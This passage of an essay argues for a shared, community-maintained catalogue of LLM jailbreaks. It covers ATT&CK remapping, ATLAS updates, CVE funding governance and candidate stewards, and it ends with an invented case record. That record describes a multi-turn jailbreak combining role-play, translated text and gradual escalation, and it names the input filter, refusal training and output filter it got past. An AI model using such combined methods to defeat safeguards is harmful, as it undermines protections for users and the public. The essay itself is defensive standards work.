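The disadvantage is that the same number now has two meanings. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that each alert in its product keeps the label it had when it occurred. A search for TA0005 therefore returns old alerts about all kinds of evasion and new alerts about hiding only.

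Suppose a company's rules raise 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 70 about hiding and 30 about disabling tools. After the company relabels its rules, the monthly count for TA0005 will drop from 100 to 70, even though the intruders are behaving as before. Elastic advises customers who want both kinds to search for TA0005 and TA0112 together. They can also tell old alerts from new ones by the tactic's name, which each alert stores next to the number.

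In the remapping, most techniques kept their numbers and changed only their tactic. The main exception was Impair Defenses (T1562), whose name and subject now belonged to a tactic. The table shows what users had to do with some of the old labels.

| Old label | New label | How users could convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (TA0005), for hiding | Stealth (TA0005) | The number stays the same |
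| Defense Evasion (TA0005), for disabling defences | Defense Impairment (TA0112) | Someone has to decide what the rule detects |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | By a fixed replacement |
| Disabling a firewall (T1562.004) | Disable or Modify System Firewall (T1686) | By a fixed replacement, with a new sub-technique available for Windows |
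| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | Exploitation for Stealth (T1211) or Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) | Someone has to decide between hiding and disabling |

Elastic updated the rules it supplies, but customers had to relabel the rules they wrote themselves. Its product marks outdated labels and offers only version 19 when someone edits a rule. D3 Security recommends starting with MITRE's crosswalk, a table that matches the old entries with the new ones, and testing the rules at the same time. Testing can find broken rules, which relabeling alone would not fix.

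MITRE published the final numbers only on the day of the release, which made it difficult to prepare. Two days earlier, the blog Hive Security (2026) had told readers that rules labelled with sub-techniques of T1562 would be largely unaffected because the numbers would not change. MITRE instead merged two of these sub-techniques into T1685 and renumbered the others. A trial crosswalk would have prevented the blog's mistake. MITRE had released a trial version of its 2020 restructuring more than three months before the official one.

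The split also created a mismatch with ATLAS, whose July 2026 release still listed its jailbreak entry under the tactic Defense Evasion three months after ATT&CK had dropped that name. Anyone who uses both catalogues needs to account for the difference.

MITRE would have the same problem with its jailbreak entry, AML.T0054, if it moved encoded text, translated text and modified models elsewhere. The entry would keep its number, but a count of jailbreaks would fall on the day of the change, so analysts should record the entry's version with every label. When a steward splits an entry into two parts of similar size, retiring the old number and issuing two new ones would be safer. More searches would fail at first, but people would notice and correct them, whereas a change in what a chart measures can go unnoticed for years.

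### Twice a year or every month

ATT&CK has two main releases a year, with smaller updates in between, so a new entry can take several months to appear. In November 2025, the month after version 18 came out, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which an AI agent had done most of the work. The campaign was added to ATT&CK in version 19, in April 2026.

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. Its list of past releases includes updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, with none between March and October 2024. In May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. They also describe new ways for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and a filter that shows techniques by maturity. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and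 several banks, contributed to the project behind these changes. The project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies.

The same project produced the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing a major AI incident soon after it happens. MITRE had already examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks without constant supervision. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team matched the events to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers depend on. Defenders can act on such a report immediately, without anyone having to relabel anything.

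There is a good case for updating a catalogue of jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 less than three weeks after the government restricted it, adding a new classifier against the reported technique. If a catalogue were updated every six months, the whole episode could have fallen between updates. New kinds of products, such as AI agents, also bring new kinds of attacks.

People who build on a catalogue are slow to follow its updates, even at ATT&CK's pace. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* shows which of NIST's recommended security measures apply to each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20. It relies on a mapping that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense made for version 16.1, two years earlier. That mapping doesn't cover 144 of the 706 entries, or about a fifth. If ATT&CK changed its structure every month, such works would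 probably fall further behind, and some of their makers would give up. Frequent releases also require funding for permanent staff.

Deciding how often to update the catalogue is easier if its parts can change at different speeds. Whether a given jailbreak works on a given model changes fastest, and that belongs in dated test results outside the definition. Examples, evidence labels and new candidates can change every month because they leave old labels intact. Names, scope and structure need to change at most once a year, with a trial crosswalk several months ahead. If an important new attack appears between annual revisions, the steward can publish a rapid report and give the method a temporary number, which later becomes permanent or points to the entry that covers it.

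## What a community standard would require

A shared classification needs a maintainer to review proposals, publish releases and keep old identifiers working for as long as people use it. MITRE has done this for CWE since 2006 and for the public version of ATT&CK since 2015. A research team that publishes a taxonomy of jailbreaks usually moves on to its next paper. Companies have little reason to build a taxonomy's labels into their products if nobody has agreed to maintain the taxonomy.

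### Seven requirements and their tests

The table lists what an institution would need to run a shared catalogue of jailbreaks. The tests are proposals, and a community could reasonably choose other limits.

| Requirement | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral steward | A company may prefer labels that make its own failures look minor | No company can pass or block a change alone, and none provides more than a quarter of the money |
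| Secure funding | Users depend on new entries and working identifiers | The steward could keep publishing for a year after losing its largest funder |
| Open licence | Companies build the labels into products, and someone may have to take over the list | Anyone can republish the whole catalogue, with its identifiers, without asking |
| Machine-readable format | Users have thousands of labels to update | A program can read every entry and list every change between two releases |
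| Process for proposals and disputes | Outsiders notice attacks and mistakes that the steward misses | Anyone can follow a proposal in public, and people with no stake in the outcome settle disputes |
| Crosswalks | Many users already have labels from other catalogues | Every entry names its nearest equivalent in each main catalogue, or states that none exists |
| A reason to use it | People seldom fill in a label that no record asks for | Competing developers use the labels in reports that they would write anyway |

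Neutrality is hard to test because votes are only one source of influence. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, holds three of the 24 seats on the CVE programme's board. Tod Beardsley, a board member, writes on the blog of his employer, the security company runZero, that CISA still has outsized influence because it pays for everything. The board is largely advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions about operations, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

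MITRE has a good model for handling proposals. In April 2025 it opened CWE's working queue to the public. A contributor fills in a form, and MITRE moves the proposal to a public repository where anyone can comment on it at each stage.

A community standard needs a rule about conflicts of interest before its first dispute. The CVE Board (2026) had to draft changes to its code of conduct in January 2026 because the existing procedures did not suit a complaint. Under the proposal, a small group of members without a conflict would review such complaints, and members with a conflict would take no part. A jailbreak catalogue would soon need the same rule. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic would have benefited from a definition that excluded help inside its "safety margin", and its competitors from one that included it, so neither should decide which definition to use.

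Crosswalks should also record how two entries are related. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons define a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to get round safety constraints, and treat every jailbreak as a kind of prompt injection. The ATLAS definition of a jailbreak also covers changes to the model itself, and ATLAS lists jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate techniques. If a crosswalk only paired the two definitions, a program converting ATLAS labels to MLCommons labels would relabel a case of altered weights as a prompt attack. Marking each pair as "same", "broader", "narrower" or "overlapping" would prevent this.

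### The CVE funding crisis

In April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE Board in a letter that US government funding for CVE and CWE would expire on 16 April, as eSecurity Planet's *Funding Crisis Averted* reports. Existing CVE records would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added no new ones, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Barsoum expected a lapse to harm national vulnerability databases, makers of security tools and incident response teams.

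The immediate danger lasted about a day. CISA then used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months. But several organisations had started preparing for a future without the programme, or took precautions soon afterwards:

- A CVE Board member announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to continue MITRE's work.
- Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, which The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes.
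- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began developing its own system for identifying vulnerabilities, and has since launched it.
- VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep issuing them.

These precautions were sensible, but together they could have recreated the problem that a shared list solves. When people number flaws under several schemes, they have to work out which numbers refer to the same flaw. Beardsley fears a return to that problem after more than 25 years of work to end it.

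The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. CSO Online reported in March 2026 that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a CVE Board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understands that the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now has guaranteed funding.

Outsiders cannot check this, because the contract is secret even from the board. At the January meeting a member again asked to see it, and the programme's secretariat again said it could not provide a copy. The minutes also record that there was "no funding cliff in March". An anonymous source described the contract to CSO Online as a "mystery contract with a mystery number". Users therefore don't know how long the money will last or what MITRE has to deliver in return.

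Some members of Congress want to settle the matter by law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, describes their proposal as a response to the previous year's contract trouble. They wanted to add it to the yearly defence bill. Beardsley's analysis of the text shows both what the programme would gain and what it would give up:

| Subject | Before the amendment | Under the amendment |
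|---|---|---|
| Control | MITRE operates the programme and CISA sponsors it | CISA has legal authority over the programme |
| Board | 24 seats, with no power of appointment for CISA | At most 15 members, with CISA's director appointing all the rotating ones |
| Removing members | The board governs itself | CISA's director can remove members only for causes such as neglect of duty |
| Money | CISA pays year by year | Money stays available until the programme has spent it |

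Beardsley likes the idea of a board that could order improvements and see them carried out. But he worries that explicit US control would encourage other countries to build their own systems. On 30 June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected the procedural rule for debating the defence bill, so it did not vote on the amendment.

*A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials warned in August against legal rules that would make it harder for the CVE programme to adapt. CVE Board members had expressed the same concern about prescriptive legislation in January.

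Stable funding also does not settle the quality of the records. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, as AI helped researchers find more flaws. That month, CISA proposed improvements to the programme's governance, participation, data systems and records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, explains that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released its baseline measurements. Without a baseline, outsiders cannot tell whether the records are improving.

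A jailbreak catalogue would be much smaller than CVE, but it could fail in the same way if it depended on one contract. RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025) warns about global dependence on a single registry. The steward should publish its funding agreements, including their end dates, and another organisation should hold a complete copy of the catalogue.

Charging AI developers a fee instead of using government money would make neutrality harder to maintain, because the catalogue describes those developers' failures. Combining money from governments, developers and companies that buy AI would be safer, with a limit on each funder's share.

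### Possible stewards

Five organisations already control something that a shared catalogue would need.

| Organisation | What it controls now | Main advantage | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, and the operation of CVE | Permanent identifiers and long experience of changing them | Detailed jailbreak entries and close involvement of model developers |
| NIST | A taxonomy of attacks on AI, and the US vulnerability database | Definitions that other documents can cite | A list of attacks with links to cases and defences |
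| OWASP | A list of ten risks for applications built on language models | A familiar format for software developers | Separate jailbreak entries and identifiers that stay the same |
| MLCommons | A jailbreak benchmark and its taxonomy | A direct use for the labels in tests | Classes for multi-turn attacks, translated text and modified models |
| Frontier Model Forum | An agreement under which its members exchange reports | Access to developers' private evidence | A public catalogue and independence from developers |

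Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for helping to expand ATLAS. These organisations have experience using or defending AI systems, but only Microsoft is also a large developer of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, though such developers have the logs that show which safeguard a jailbreak got past.

MLCommons has attracted more people from AI developers. Contributors to its taxonomy work for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, among others, and for universities and research institutes. MLCommons also partners with IMDA, a Singapore government agency that develops tools for testing AI. However, no contributor lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, and an employee's contribution does not commit the company to using the taxonomy.

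NIST fell behind in labelling CVE records in 2024, which is a reason for caution about asking it to maintain a catalogue of attacks. It would be a good publisher of definitions, which need less daily work.

Maple and colleagues write that their definition of a jailbreak agrees with emerging terminology from ISO, the international standards organisation. A shared definition would help every catalogue and should rarely need to change, but a list of attacks that takes new candidates every month is a poor fit for a formal standard.

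MITRE is the best choice of steward because ATLAS already has the identifiers, the data format and a way for outsiders to submit proposals. MITRE should first create a board that includes model developers, AI users and independent researchers, with the power to settle disputes about entries. An advisory role like the CVE Board's would not be enough. MLCommons could then use the entries in its benchmark, and the Frontier Model Forum could add them to the reports its members exchange.

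A new foundation would be more independent, but it would start without users or a record of maintaining anything. The CVE Foundation reconsidered its plans once CVE's funding seemed secure. Allor asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" His argument applies here too, provided that MITRE accepts outside direction.

### Reasons for companies to use the list

CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, is little used. To avoid the same outcome, a jailbreak catalogue needs a field in documents that companies already produce or will soon have to produce.

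Buyers could create such a field through their contracts. A hospital that wants to use a language model could ask each supplier for test results by attack class, with the test date and the safeguards that were active. The contract should require success rates and numbers of attempts, because a supplier asked only which classes it had covered could claim all of them after trying one easy example from each.

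Requiring companies to report incidents would produce more data, but the reports would be hard to compare if each company could describe attacks in its own words. The reporting form would need a field for the attack class, with an "unknown" option for cases the company is still investigating.

A law that names a particular catalogue could move companies to it, whether or not it is technically better. For example, CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. A law on jailbreak reports could require a label from a public catalogue and let a regulator choose which one. Legislators would then not need to act each time the catalogue changed, and the regulator could switch to another if its steward failed.

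AI companies could also use the labels in their own reports. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic used ATT&CK to label what the users did to others. With a suitable catalogue, it could also have labelled the methods they used to get past Claude's safeguards, where its logs recorded them. A safety report for a new model could give the attack success rate for each class, which an official could compare with the rates in last year's report.

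Maple and colleagues also expect demand from auditors. They argue that a company cannot justify a claim about its model's resistance to jailbreaks if nobody can explain why the test included some attacks and omitted others. MLCommons has an interest in this argument because it benefits from demand for benchmarks, but the argument is sound. A benchmark is also the quickest of these routes, because its maker can adopt the labels without waiting for a law or for every developer to agree.

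### Whether to standardise now

Without agreed classes, version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark mostly grouped prompts under informal labels. Users could see that a model had become less safe under attack, but they struggled to tell which kinds of manipulation it resisted and could not tell whether an attack that worked for one type of harm would work for another. Maple and colleagues add that organisations using the same informal label may collect different attacks under it, so their results are not comparable.

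The problem is larger across the whole field, which has more than a dozen competing taxonomies. Each team has to write its own definitions and label its own examples, and few others can reuse the work. Changing later will also take more work, because AI companies will have more labelled data to convert each year.

An early standard may lock in the wrong classes. HiddenLayer has already had to revise its list thoroughly, and nobody has yet tested whether the draft entries for ATLAS predict which defence will work. Maple and colleagues partly address this risk. Their upper classes are meant to keep their meaning permanently, while new attacks become new classes at the lowest level, so old cases never have to be reclassified. The group also plans to report benchmark results for a first tier of representative attacks and leave other tiers for research.

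Making the upper classes permanent is a weakness if one of them turns out to be a mistake. It is safer to standardise the identifiers, the separate axes and the format of a case record first. The standard could start with the four most distinct draft entries and keep the others as candidates until someone has tested them.

A steward or an influential contributor may also shape the catalogue to suit its products. A security company such as HiddenLayer or Zenity could honestly believe that the attacks its product detects deserve the most detail. Requiring independent evidence and barring members from decisions where they have a conflict of interest would reduce this bias. An open licence also lets users copy the catalogue and continue it elsewhere as a last resort. They should do this rarely, because two versions would divide the field again.

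The third objection is that companies will treat the catalogue as a checklist, as has already happened with ATT&CK's coverage charts. A jailbreak catalogue can make this harder by having no "covered" status. Each test result would instead give the number of variants and attempts, the success rate, and the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocked.

Companies could still invent a total score for their advertisements, as vendors did with MITRE's evaluation results. The steward could let anyone copy the catalogue's text but reserve its name for claims that link to a full test record. Buyers could then check those claims easily, although this would not stop every misleading claim.

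On balance, the objections justify keeping the standard small and provisional, but not delaying it. Separate lists are already causing visible problems, while the steward can avoid most of the harm from a wrong entry by keeping uncertain entries provisional. Box-ticking will be a risk whenever a standard is introduced, so waiting would do little to reduce it.

### A complete record

The three analysts filed the same jailbreak under translation, role-play and multi-turn attacks, but they could have entered it as a single case. The record below uses the draft entries. Its case number, message numbers, dates and findings are invented.

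| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case number | JB-2026-0417 |
| Version of the labels | Draft 1.0 |
| Form of the input | Reframed request (messages 2 to 9); translated text (messages 7 and 9) |
| Delivery | Gradual escalation (messages 2, 5, 7 and 9) |
| Access | Black-box, through an ordinary customer account |
| Mechanism | Unknown |
| Combination | Three methods together; nobody has tested them separately |
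| Harm sought | Recorded in the restricted part of the file |
| Result | The model gave the withheld help, and a person checked the answer |
| Evidence | Realized; transcript not public |
| Latest known success | 3 November 2026, on the model version named in the file |
| Affected safeguards | The input filter missed the translated passages; trained refusal failed; the output filter did not block the answer; account monitoring flagged the conversation a day later |
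| Defences tested | None yet |
| Disclosure | Only developers receive the name of the language until 1 February 2027 |

Message numbers let another analyst check each label against the part of the conversation it refers to. A separate result for each safeguard helps the developer decide which one to repair.

A second part of the record links the case to the existing catalogues.

| Catalogue | Nearest entry | Relationship |
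|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054 | Broader than any of the three labels |
| HiddenLayer's APE | Translated Language | Close to translated text |
| HiddenLayer's APE | Crescendo | Close to gradual escalation |
| HiddenLayer's APE | Pretexting, or role-playing | Overlaps with reframed request |
| NIST's taxonomy | Three classes in different parts | One for each method |
| OWASP's Top 10 (2025) | Prompt injection, LLM01 | Broader |
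| MLCommons, version 0.7 | None | Multi-turn attacks and other languages are outside its scope |
| CWE | None established | The cause is unknown |
| ATT&CK | None | An entry would apply only if the user went on to attack a network |

A search for any of the three labels will find this case, and an official who counts case numbers will count it once.

The developer should then fill in the empty field for defences. It could replay the conversation in a closed test with the translated passages in English, and then again without the story. If the attack fails in English, extending the input filter to the rare language is a promising repair. If the attack still works, that repair won't be enough on its own, and the developer should also examine how the model and its filters handle the whole conversation.
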